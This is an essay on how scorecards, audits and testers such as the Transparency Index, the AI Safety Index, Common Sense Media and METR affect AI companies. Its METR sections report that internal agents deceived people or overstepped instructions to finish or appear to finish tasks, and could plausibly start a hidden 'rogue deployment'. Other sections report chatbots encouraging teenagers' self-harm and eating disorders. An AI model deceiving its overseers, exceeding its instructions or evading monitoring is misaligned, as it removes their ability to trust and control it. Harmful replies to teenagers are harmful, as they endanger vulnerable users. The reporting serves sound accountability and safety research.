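Scorecards grade AI companies on matters such as what they disclose, how they look for dangers and who can stop a release, whereas benchmarks score their models. Crash-test ratings led carmakers to strengthen their cars, but people who grade AI companies have no measure as definite as a crash test and rely heavily on what the companies publish. The best early evidence that public naming can change AI companies comes from researchers who tested products directly, in this case face-analysis software.

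### Three companies named, two left out

In May 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess from a photograph whether somebody is a man or a woman. They used pictures of members of parliament, of whom about 45% were women and 46% had darker skin. The usual test sets had far fewer of either. Their study, Gender Shades, found that all three programs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The researchers needed no special access because any software developer could use the programs. They sent the companies the results in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018.

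Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. By then all three companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. The gap in the table is a program's highest error rate for any group minus its lowest, in percentage points.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
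| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |

Buolamwini and Raji also tested Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had left out. Amazon's program was wrong 8.7% of the time overall and 31.4% of the time on darker-skinned women. The figures for Kairos were 6.6% and 22.5%.

These results don't show that only the named companies improved, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Those two may have improved too, from a worse start. Two companies also make a small comparison group, and the researchers did not choose them at random. They picked Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the Gender Shades results.

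Still, the audit probably influenced the three companies. They made their largest improvements on darker-skinned women, the group Gender Shades had highlighted, though they had little room to improve on lighter-skinned men. The researchers had not shared their photographs, so the companies could not train on them. IBM's new version was ready in time for Buolamwini to present its results when the original study came out. IBM must therefore have started work before the public reacted, probably because it knew publication was coming.

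The companies may have fixed only what the researchers measured. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in guessing gender, the task on which researchers had publicly audited both. Both companies, including Amazon, once a comparison company, had released updates after researchers named them in those audits. But this resembles the SUVs with a stronger driver's side, and a customer who used the software for another task might have gained little.

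### A hundred questions about disclosure

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have run the Foundation Model Transparency Index since October 2023. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses, such as the one behind a chatbot. The index's stated aim is to encourage developers to share more about how they build and release their models (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023).

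The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company discloses enough. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and cost. Another 30 concern the model itself, including how the company tested it for risks, and 36 concern its use, including how the company handles misuse. A company can earn some points by explaining why it can't answer, for example because a supplier holds the information or a contract forbids disclosure.

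Companies can respond to their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores before publication. In 2023 the researchers gathered public information, scored it and let companies contest the result. Since 2024 they have also asked companies to fill in a report covering every indicator. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers scored each answer separately, and the team sent every company its draft scores with reasons. Companies had a week to reply, and many then exchanged emails or held meetings with the team. On average, companies clarified or added to about 19 answers, and their scores rose by almost ten points.

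The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Much of the rise in 2024 came from information that companies published for the first time in reports requested for the index, covering about 17 indicators per company. Several companies revealed how much computing power they had used for training. Some points took little effort to earn, such as those for stating that a company had not used human labour to create training data. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) credits the index "in tandem with other interventions" for the improvement, which seems fair because the index at least determined what the companies wrote down and when.

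The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers made the test stricter and added companies that disclosed little. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and 55 were entirely new. But scores also fell for seven of the nine companies that were in the index both years. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. The other two rose, IBM from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72.

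### What companies stopped disclosing

Some points were lost because companies disclosed less, not because the indicators changed. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, said that it trained its earlier model on 1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and estimated the energy used and carbon emitted. It gave none of these figures for its 2025 model. Meta published a list of the kinds of harmful behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2, but neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it described how it warned, suspended and banned users who broke its rules, but it gave much less detail about this in its report on o3.

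In these cases the old information is still public, but it describes models the companies have since replaced. Readers have less information about the current models.

Lawsuits and competition give companies good reasons to disclose less. Describing training data can help authors who are suing over copyright. Google told the researchers that publishing how much computing power it used, together with other details, could help competitors work out its methods. Anthropic cited competitive reasons for withholding information on 27 indicators. The index scored companies on openness while competition was making openness riskier for them, and the scores alone did not stop companies from disclosing less.

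IBM had the opposite incentive. A business that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want to know about the training data, and IBM advertises its models as trustworthy. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues treat IBM's score as evidence that the index improves incentives. Almost all of IBM's answers copy the format of the index's own examples, so the index clearly shaped what IBM published, but it's less clear that the index made IBM want to publish it.

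The 2025 edition links one other change, in security disclosure, to its own work. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, but by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't show the size of the index's effect, but some of the 8 described their protections for the first time because they were asked to for the index.

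### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, has published its AI Safety Index since 2024. Its graders judge both how well a company manages risk and how much it discloses. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's written plan for deciding when a model has become too dangerous to develop or release without extra protection. The existential safety domain covers a company's plans to keep highly advanced AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

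The institute's staff collected model reports, research papers, test results and companies' survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then gave each company a grade from A to F in each domain. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, Robert Trager of Oxford and Yi Zeng of Beijing. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators and gave written reasons. The institute averages the grades and keeps each expert's grades confidential.

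The overall grades below, and the two domains with the highest and lowest marks, come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
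| Z.ai | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | D- | F |

The institute also campaigns. It organised the 2023 open letter asking AI developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In early 2026 it began a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal AI safety rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, complained in December 2025, in an article carried by Magzter, that AI was the only American industry making powerful technology that was "completely unregulated". That was an exaggeration, since California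 had already passed a transparency law for frontier developers.

### Grades, laws and rivals

Some companies have improved in ways the graders wanted. Meta failed in the first AI Safety Index, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By July 2026 it had a D+, and the Future of Life Institute praised the detail in its safety framework. But the institute notes that Meta and four other developers published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. In its list of each company's progress, the institute does not attribute any of the improvements to the grades.

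Google DeepMind added manipulation to the dangers in its framework, which the institute counts as progress. Wan and colleagues connect the addition to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation among the risks developers should manage. Google had signed the code, which gave it a stronger reason to make the change than the prospect of a better score.

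Bad publicity had mixed results. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported the December 2025 grades under a headline that named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as among the worst. Seven months later, Meta's grade had risen slightly and the other two had dropped to an F. Small changes in grade mean little, because the experts can change their standards as models become more powerful. Even so, the two drops don't suggest that low grades put much pressure on developers.

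In the most important recent change, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that voluntary commitments were eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The experts criticised Anthropic for its retreat, but it kept its C+ and its first place, so a company that leads a weak field can give up an important promise without getting a lower grade.

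The AI Safety Index recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding the company's internal safety advisers, and that Anthropic restore its pledge to pause. The institute says companies could raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", but these two changes would mean giving up control or risking falling behind a rival. The fix for the problems reported in Gender Shades was much easier. A company could retrain its program in a few months, its customers got a better product, and the same test would show the improvement.

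Laws and public grading can also reinforce each other, which makes it harder to credit either one for an improvement. Wan and colleagues report that the first Transparency Index influenced the EU's disclosure rules for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress. The EU now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and some of the index's indicators now follow the official template. If scores on training data rise in the next edition, the law will probably deserve most of the direct credit, though the researchers could claim some for helping to persuade lawmakers.

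### Paperwork and conduct

A company can get a good grade for its documents even if its models are unsafe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the grades don't certify how safely a model behaves in use. This applies even more to the Transparency Index, which gives points for describing a practice even if the practice is poor. Its researchers can check whether IBM stated that one of its models cost $10 million, but they can't verify the figure without access to IBM's accounts. A company with an excellent score could still release a chatbot with the fault in the warfarin example.

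Disclosure does help outsiders check companies' conduct, though. Outsiders could show that four companies had retreated from their promises to pause only because the companies had put those promises in writing. A detailed account of a risk test also lets other researchers repeat it. Among the companies in the 2025 index, only IBM published enough detail to allow this, while OpenAI, Anthropic and AI21 Labs reported results that outsiders could not fully reproduce.

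The AI Safety Index tries to assess what companies do as well as what their policies say. Its experts rated the text of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonably well, but said the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred criticism. They also considered safety benchmark results and reports of harm caused by models. This is an improvement on counting policies, but most of the evidence about internal practice still comes from the companies, journalists or former staff.

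SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' risk management against a fixed list of criteria, drawn partly from older industries where accidents can be disastrous. Its ratings depend less on each grader's judgement than those in the AI Safety Index, but even more on what a company has put in writing.

### Graders with opinions

Two of the seven experts on the AI Safety Index's panel run campaign groups. David Krueger founded Evitable, and Sneha Revanur leads Encode, which advocates AI regulation. Some of the panel's judgements also depend on political values. For example, the experts marked companies down for working with the armed forces, but a grader who thinks democracies need military AI might have praised that work.

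The institute can reply that the experts are named, that most are academics, and that it publishes the evidence they used. A grader who is equally harsh to every company lowers all the grades without changing their order. But because the individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't remove one expert's grades and see whether the ranking changes. Publishing them, even without names, would answer much of this objection with no downside.

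The Transparency Index, which has different graders, also puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and Meta, with Mistral and xAI near the bottom. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both indexes reward disclosure. The Transparency Index also has smaller conflicts of interest of its own, which it discloses at length. One of its leaders, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025, after the scores were final according to the paper. Rishi Bommasani, the colleague who reviewed Klyman's work, had helped to write the EU's code of practice. The team also used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude to look for information about six companies, including Anthropic, though people checked everything it found.

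### Companies that decline to answer

Neither index can compel a company to take part. For the Transparency Index, 14 of 19 companies filed reports in 2024, but only 7 of 23 did so in 2025. One company said its staff were too busy. Another said this kind of transparency did not suit a business that sells to other companies, a claim that IBM and Writer had disproved.

The researchers prepared reports themselves for six companies that they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. On average, these companies scored about half as much as those that filed their own reports. This is partly because companies that don't file lose points for facts that outsiders can't find, such as an internal organisation chart. But these companies were also more secretive, averaging 3.5 points on six indicators that depend only on public material, compared with 4.6 for the companies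 that filed.

So a prominent developer can't avoid a score by refusing to answer, much as a carmaker can't avoid a Euro NCAP rating by declining to sponsor one. Less prominent developers that refuse are left out of the ranking rather than ranked last. In 2025, Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and seven other companies neither filed a report nor received a score.

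## Common Sense Media's tests of chatbots for children

Scorecards mostly grade AI companies' written statements, whereas Common Sense Media tests their products. The American nonprofit, which has long told parents which films and games suit which ages, has rated AI systems since 2023, according to Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024). Its methods resemble those of Consumer Reports, but its finances differ, with about half of its money coming from philanthropy, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. It also campaigns for child-safety laws, and in January 2026 it proposed one jointly with OpenAI, whose products it rates.

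### Posing as teenagers

The researchers first collect what a company has published or told them about a product and list its features. They then write a test plan based on expert advice, published benchmarks and messages that real teenagers have typed into AI systems. They pose as a range of teenagers to work through the plan, and judge the product against eight principles. Overall ratings run from minimal to unacceptable risk.

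Common Sense Media tests chatbots with Brainstorm, a mental-health laboratory at Stanford's medical school. Testers use accounts that give a teenager's age, so they see whatever protections the company offers users that young. Like Consumer Reports' secret shoppers, they are hard for the company to tell from ordinary customers. The company usually gets the results two business days before publication, so it can prepare a statement but has little time to fix the chatbot.

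Some dangers appear only in long conversations. In one wide-ranging chat, a tester told Meta AI that she loved her sister, liked history and had got her weight down to 81 pounds. The chatbot saved her weight and her hunger to its memory, but not her sister or the history lessons, and brought up her weight and hunger again in later chats, according to Common Sense Media's *Meta AI*. A tester who could afford only single questions, like the nonprofit in the warfarin example, would have missed this.

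### One conversation in five

In August 2025, Common Sense Media announced that Meta AI posed unacceptable risks to teenagers. When a tester with a 14-year-old's account described an extreme diet, Meta AI recommended weight-loss influencers. It went along with plans for a joint suicide, and some of its characters claimed to be real people who had seen the tester in a school hallway. The assessment also found that Meta had improved its filters for sexual content, though the filters still missed some role-play.

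Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI ratings, told a Senate subcommittee that even when messages clearly mentioned self-harm or suicide, only about one conversation in five led to an appropriate crisis response. *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025) doesn't give the number of conversations. If it was two out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 51%. If it was 40 out of 200, the range would be 15% to 26%. Meta had far more data when it tested rival chatbots with teenage-style messages. One round, completed that August, used more than 45,000 prompts, according to eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*.

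A single conversation in which a chatbot goes along with a teenager's suicide plan is enough to show that the safeguards can fail badly, though it doesn't show how often they do. The Washington Post reviewed the tests, and Torney said that independent checks had confirmed many of the results. Fowler, the columnist who wrote the Post's story, has since joined Common Sense, so he can no longer serve as an outside check on it.

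### Why Meta changed its rules

On 29 August, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or potentially inappropriate romance with teenagers. *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users* (Zeff, 2025) reported that the change followed an investigation into Meta's lack of safeguards for minors. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* recounts that Reuters had revealed Meta's internal chatbot rules earlier that month. A Senate inquiry into "romantic" conversations with minors was also beginning. Also in August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI.

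Reuters and the Senate probably did more than Common Sense to force the announcement. But the Senate was asking about romance, while Meta's list also included self-harm, suicide and eating disorders, which were prominent in the Common Sense assessment. The rating and the Raine lawsuit may each have influenced what the new rules covered.

Torney complained that only Meta's crisis-communications staff had responded to the findings, whereas other companies usually sent product-safety staff. On 12 September his testers could still get harmful replies about eating disorders. When one tester praised a laxative and talked about telling all her friends about it, Meta AI called this nice. Meta had told the BBC the updates were still in progress, so two weeks was perhaps too soon to judge them, but teenagers were using the chatbot in the meantime.

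In October Meta announced parental controls for its chatbots, including daily time limits and summaries of conversations. The assessment had asked for more parental control, but Meta had already told the BBC in April that parents would be able to see which chatbots their teenagers had used. In February 2026, while Meta was in the middle of two trials (Ortutay, 2026), Instagram said it would alert parents whose children repeatedly searched for terms about suicide or self-harm. When Meta later promised similar alerts about AI chats, the children's advocacy group Fairplay called this a step in the right direction but advised scepticism, because it had found two-thirds of the safety tools for Instagram's teen accounts ineffective or missing.

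Meta did not accept the main recommendation, which was to close Meta AI to under-18s until it had completely rebuilt the safety systems. Parents had little power to insist, because Meta AI came with Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook and nobody could switch it off. A family can respond to a bad crash-test rating by buying another car, but a parent who wanted to act on Meta AI's rating had to persuade a teenager to ignore the chatbot or give up the apps.

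### Google and the companion apps

In September 2025, Common Sense Media rated both of the versions of Google's Gemini for young people "High Risk", one for under-13s and one for teenagers. Both appeared to be the adult product with some extra safety features, according to the organization's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025). In one test of the teenage version, the tester described symptoms of a brief psychotic disorder and then claimed to have made a tool that predicted the future. Gemini replied enthusiastically and asked what insights this "crystal ball" gave.

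Google admitted that some of Gemini's responses weren't working as intended and said it had added safeguards. It also suspected that the testers had used features unavailable to under-18s, but it couldn't be sure because it hadn't seen their questions. Publishing some of the questions after the tests would have let outsiders settle this dispute.

Google was responding to the report's findings, so the rating almost certainly prompted these changes. Their effect is less clear. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) rated the schools version of Gemini high risk for child safety and found its mental-health support inappropriate for schools, but this doesn't show whether the version for teenagers had improved.

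Companion apps had done even worse. In April 2025 Common Sense concluded that Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and similar products posed unacceptable risks to under-18s and that no one under 18 should use them, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025). Six months later Character.AI announced a ban on under-18s. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) links the ban to several lawsuits, including one over the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. The Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September. Character.AI adopted the policy Common Sense had recommended, but only after the legal pressure had grown, so the rating was probably a minor cause.

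OpenAI's parental controls likewise followed the Raine lawsuit. xAI put Grok's image tools behind a paywall after users and governments protested about sexualised pictures. According to *'Among the worst we've seen'*, Common Sense's report on Grok criticised the paywall, so the report can't have prompted xAI to introduce it.

Companies seem to have worked hardest on preventing suicide, the danger that had brought them lawsuits and bad publicity. When Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on teenage mental health, Torney acknowledged the companies' work on suicide prevention, but the chatbots still failed with other conditions, including anxiety, eating disorders, mania and psychosis. Carmakers had similarly strengthened the driver's side of their cars first.

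### A veto, two ballot measures and a law

Common Sense also tried to get its recommendations into law. In 2025 it sponsored AB 1064, a California bill to stop companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexual conversations with them. The state senate narrowed the bill considerably and passed it with support from both parties. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

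Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, arguing that it could unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the industry's lobbying, which probably had some effect. But Newsom's objection was also reasonable, because chatbots are so unpredictable that a company could struggle to prove its own would never misbehave in these ways. The same month, he signed a milder law, SB 243, which requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind minors every three hours to take a break.

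California also lets campaigners put proposed laws directly to voters. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that Common Sense launched a ballot measure in October and OpenAI launched its own in December. OpenAI's measure largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense's would have banned children from some AI systems, according to CalMatters (2026).

On 9 January 2026 the two organisations dropped their rival measures and announced a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages and banned advertising aimed at children (Axios, *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*, 2026). OpenAI planned to spend at least $10 million on getting it onto the ballot, according to a report carried by MEXC. In return for a single measure, Common Sense gave up its proposals to ban phones in schools and to give families a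 right to sue AI companies.

The joint measure never reached voters. By 12 February OpenAI had decided not to go ahead, and Fairplay (2026) and the advocacy group Encode welcomed the decision in a statement. Legislators then built on the measure's framework in two parallel bills, one of which, SB 1119, passed the state senate by 39 votes to none. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, with OpenAI's support. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that it limits the time minors can spend with chatbots, requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and could make companies liable if they fail to act. The July draft also included yearly independent audits and let harmed children or their parents sue.

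Common Sense deserves some of the credit for SB 1119. Citizen Portal's *Sen. Padilla seeks new rules for child-facing chatbots* reports that the senator presenting the bill cited its research with the Stanford laboratory. But Adam Raine's mother spoke at the same hearing, and supporters called the bill Adam's Law. His death probably helped the bill as much as the Firestone scandal had helped rollover tests.

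### Bargaining with a company it rates

Common Sense Media and OpenAI had already agreed in January 2024, before the joint measure, to collaborate on AI guidelines and educational materials, according to THE Journal's *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education* (2024). Writing a law together was more controversial than that fairly ordinary partnership, because the law would bind OpenAI and its competitors.

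A coalition of child-safety and technology groups objected that the joint measure defined harm too narrowly, limited enforcement and restricted families' ability to bring claims. Encode's Billen pointed out in another report carried by MEXC that only OpenAI had the legal power to withdraw the measure or pay for signatures. Common Sense had therefore backed a campaign that OpenAI could end at any time.

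Such a deal also creates a conflict of interest for a rater. If Common Sense had found a serious new fault in ChatGPT in late January, while OpenAI was deciding whether to pay for signatures, publishing it might have lost the group its ballot measure, and waiting a month would have left children exposed. Consumers Union avoided this conflict by campaigning for rollover tests without writing the rules with Suzuki.

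Common Sense Media (2026) defended the deal by saying it had written the joint measure itself, and called it the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the country. The joint text went well beyond OpenAI's own proposal. OpenAI had fought AB 1064 in 2025 but supported SB 1119 a year later. The negotiations, the Raine lawsuit and the lopsided vote in the state senate may all have helped to change its position.

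Legislators later made companies liable and still kept OpenAI's support, which suggests that Common Sense conceded more than it needed to. This was harder to see in January, when the group had just lost its bill to a veto and faced an opponent with at least $10 million to spend.

Common Sense Media's relationship with OpenAI does not appear to have softened its ratings of the company. PBS reported in 2025 that Common Sense Media had labelled ChatGPT a "moderate risk", but the organisation later rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk". It also advised teenagers not to use Sora, OpenAI's video generator, because of its unacceptable risks.

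### Money from the makers

In May 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) launched the Youth AI Safety Institute to expand this testing, with crash-test ratings as its model. The institute began with a budget of $20 million a year, according to CNN. Its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation and philanthropists. By contrast, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which publishes crash-test ratings, takes no money from carmakers.

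The Youth AI Safety Institute states that some of its funders make products it tests, and it says it has complete control over what it publishes. It also bars current employees of its funders from its advisory board. But its launch announcement listed the funders without the amount each had given. The amounts matter because the institute could carry on without AI companies' money if it made up 5% of the budget, but would have to dismiss staff if it made up half. Epoch AI publishes the amounts of large donations it receives, and the institute could do the same.

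Common Sense has rated Anthropic's Claude more favourably than any other chatbot it has rated. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because Common Sense rated Claude "minimal risk" in 2024, well before the institute existed, and had raised that to "moderate risk" by the time Tech Policy Press described the launch. Meta AI and Grok, whose makers are not among the announced funders, both have the worst rating. Future ratings will be easier to trust if the institute also publishes how many conversations it ran and how often each chatbot failed.

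The institute plans to build open-source tests that developers can run on their own models. Outsiders could use the tests to check its results, which would ease some doubts about its funding. Developers could also train their chatbots to pass the tests, so the institute will still need testers who pose as teenagers and ask unpublished questions.

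## METR's assessments inside AI companies

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies models that developers use only internally. Outsiders can't test these models by opening an account, as Common Sense Media's testers can when they pose as teenagers on Meta AI, so METR has to persuade developers to give it access. It wants to know whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks largely by themselves.

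METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit. The team tested GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. METR later said that these early tests were not audits. It was right to clarify this, because people expect an auditor to tell them if a model fails, and testers bound by confidentiality couldn't promise to do so.

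METR still tests individual models shortly before release. In September 2026 it had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and gave the model five tasks, mainly to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. METR (2026) disclosed that it drafted a summary, that Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and that METR approved the final text. The assessment was not meant to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety policy.

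Since January 2025, however, METR has argued that testing models before release is inadequate for managing risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. METR's largest project so far therefore assessed companies instead of models.

### Four companies in one month

METR carried out the assessment behind its Frontier Risk Report between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). They also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

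METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR published a public report in May. The companies received a draft a week beforehand and could comment, but they had no right to approve it. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval.

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It tested the agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own systems. Agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that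 had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made such a deployment highly robust against attempts to stop it, but it expected the robustness they could plausibly achieve to increase substantially in the coming months.

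This conclusion rests partly on the companies' word. METR thought monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work, in part because the companies had said they did not intentionally train the reasoning to look legible. Outsiders cannot easily check a statement about training the way they can check a benchmark score by rerunning the test. The California regulators who approved Audi's diesels in March 2015 were in a similar position.

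### Leaving without a trace

METR admitted that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability." The most important of the explanations it gave was that companies could withdraw without METR telling anyone. A company could do this for any reason until it had approved the use of its non-public information.

Suppose that one developer in five has a serious safety problem. Half of the developers with a problem leave the assessment because they expect a bad result, and a tenth of the others leave because they are busy. About 12% of the developers that stay have a serious problem, compared with about 56% of those that leave. Readers who could see which developers had left would become much more suspicious of them, but readers who can't may take the 12% as typical of the whole industry.

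The four companies that stayed include the best-known American developers, so any company that withdrew must be among the others. Amazon, for instance, is on METR's list of companies it has worked with on pilot risk assessments, but it isn't in the Frontier Risk Report. Its absence is not evidence that it withdrew, because METR may never have asked it to take part or may have worked with it on something else. Outsiders can't tell, and the same is true of xAI.

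The exit clause gave METR a reason not to upset companies, even if none of them left, because a company could leave and withdraw its information. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected both its decision to offer a silent exit and smaller choices, such as setting "a relatively high bar" for which redactions it would contest.

The clause can reasonably be defended, because no template existed for this kind of assessment and some companies might have refused to begin without a way out. Readers would not have known about a company that refused at the start either. But METR could keep most of this benefit and inform readers better by publishing the list of companies it had invited before any of them had seen a result. A second round, which METR tentatively planned for late 2026, would also help, because people would notice if one of the original four companies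 were missing.

### What METR left out

The companies could redact or anonymise any of their non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. It also said that "a number of interesting pieces of color" were left out without any note in the text. Readers therefore have METR's assurance that nothing else important is missing, but they can't tell how much was removed.

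METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". Any careful evaluator drops claims it can't defend, and Stiftung Warentest would have avoided a lawsuit if it had done so with its claim about Ritter's chocolate. But METR describes this filter only for unflattering claims. If it didn't also remove weak claims in a company's favour, its report would be more favourable than the evidence supports.

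METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This probably made it easier to recruit four competitors, but METR gave up one of the main ways ratings have changed other industries. Carmakers, for example, hurried to improve because buyers could see that a rival's car had scored better. A business customer who reads the Frontier Risk Report learns that the industry has a problem, but not which supplier manages it best.

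A commenter under METR's summary wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That was a fair description of the pilot, but it became somewhat less true in the autumn of 2026, after several companies had publicly pledged to work with outside evaluators and would have been embarrassed to have none.

### Marking Anthropic's homework

METR has dealt with Anthropic more often than with other companies, because Anthropic writes reports on risks from its own models and asks METR to review them. The first report, in 2025, covered sabotage, or harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with parts of the argument. Anthropic had described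 the exercise as practice for obligations it might later face under its own safety framework.

METR was harsher in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, and mostly criticized the reasoning behind that conclusion. It wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that "we do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion".

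The October review covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

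METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. It attributed the low risk mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to do that much harm, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

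A verdict that depends on limited capabilities will stop holding when the models improve, whereas one that depends on good safeguards might last longer. Readers could easily miss this difference. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the review under a heading that accurately states that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that risk was low. A busy investor will probably remember only that risk was low.

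### Just under two

In November METR published two more documents about Anthropic, after what it called a high-access assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

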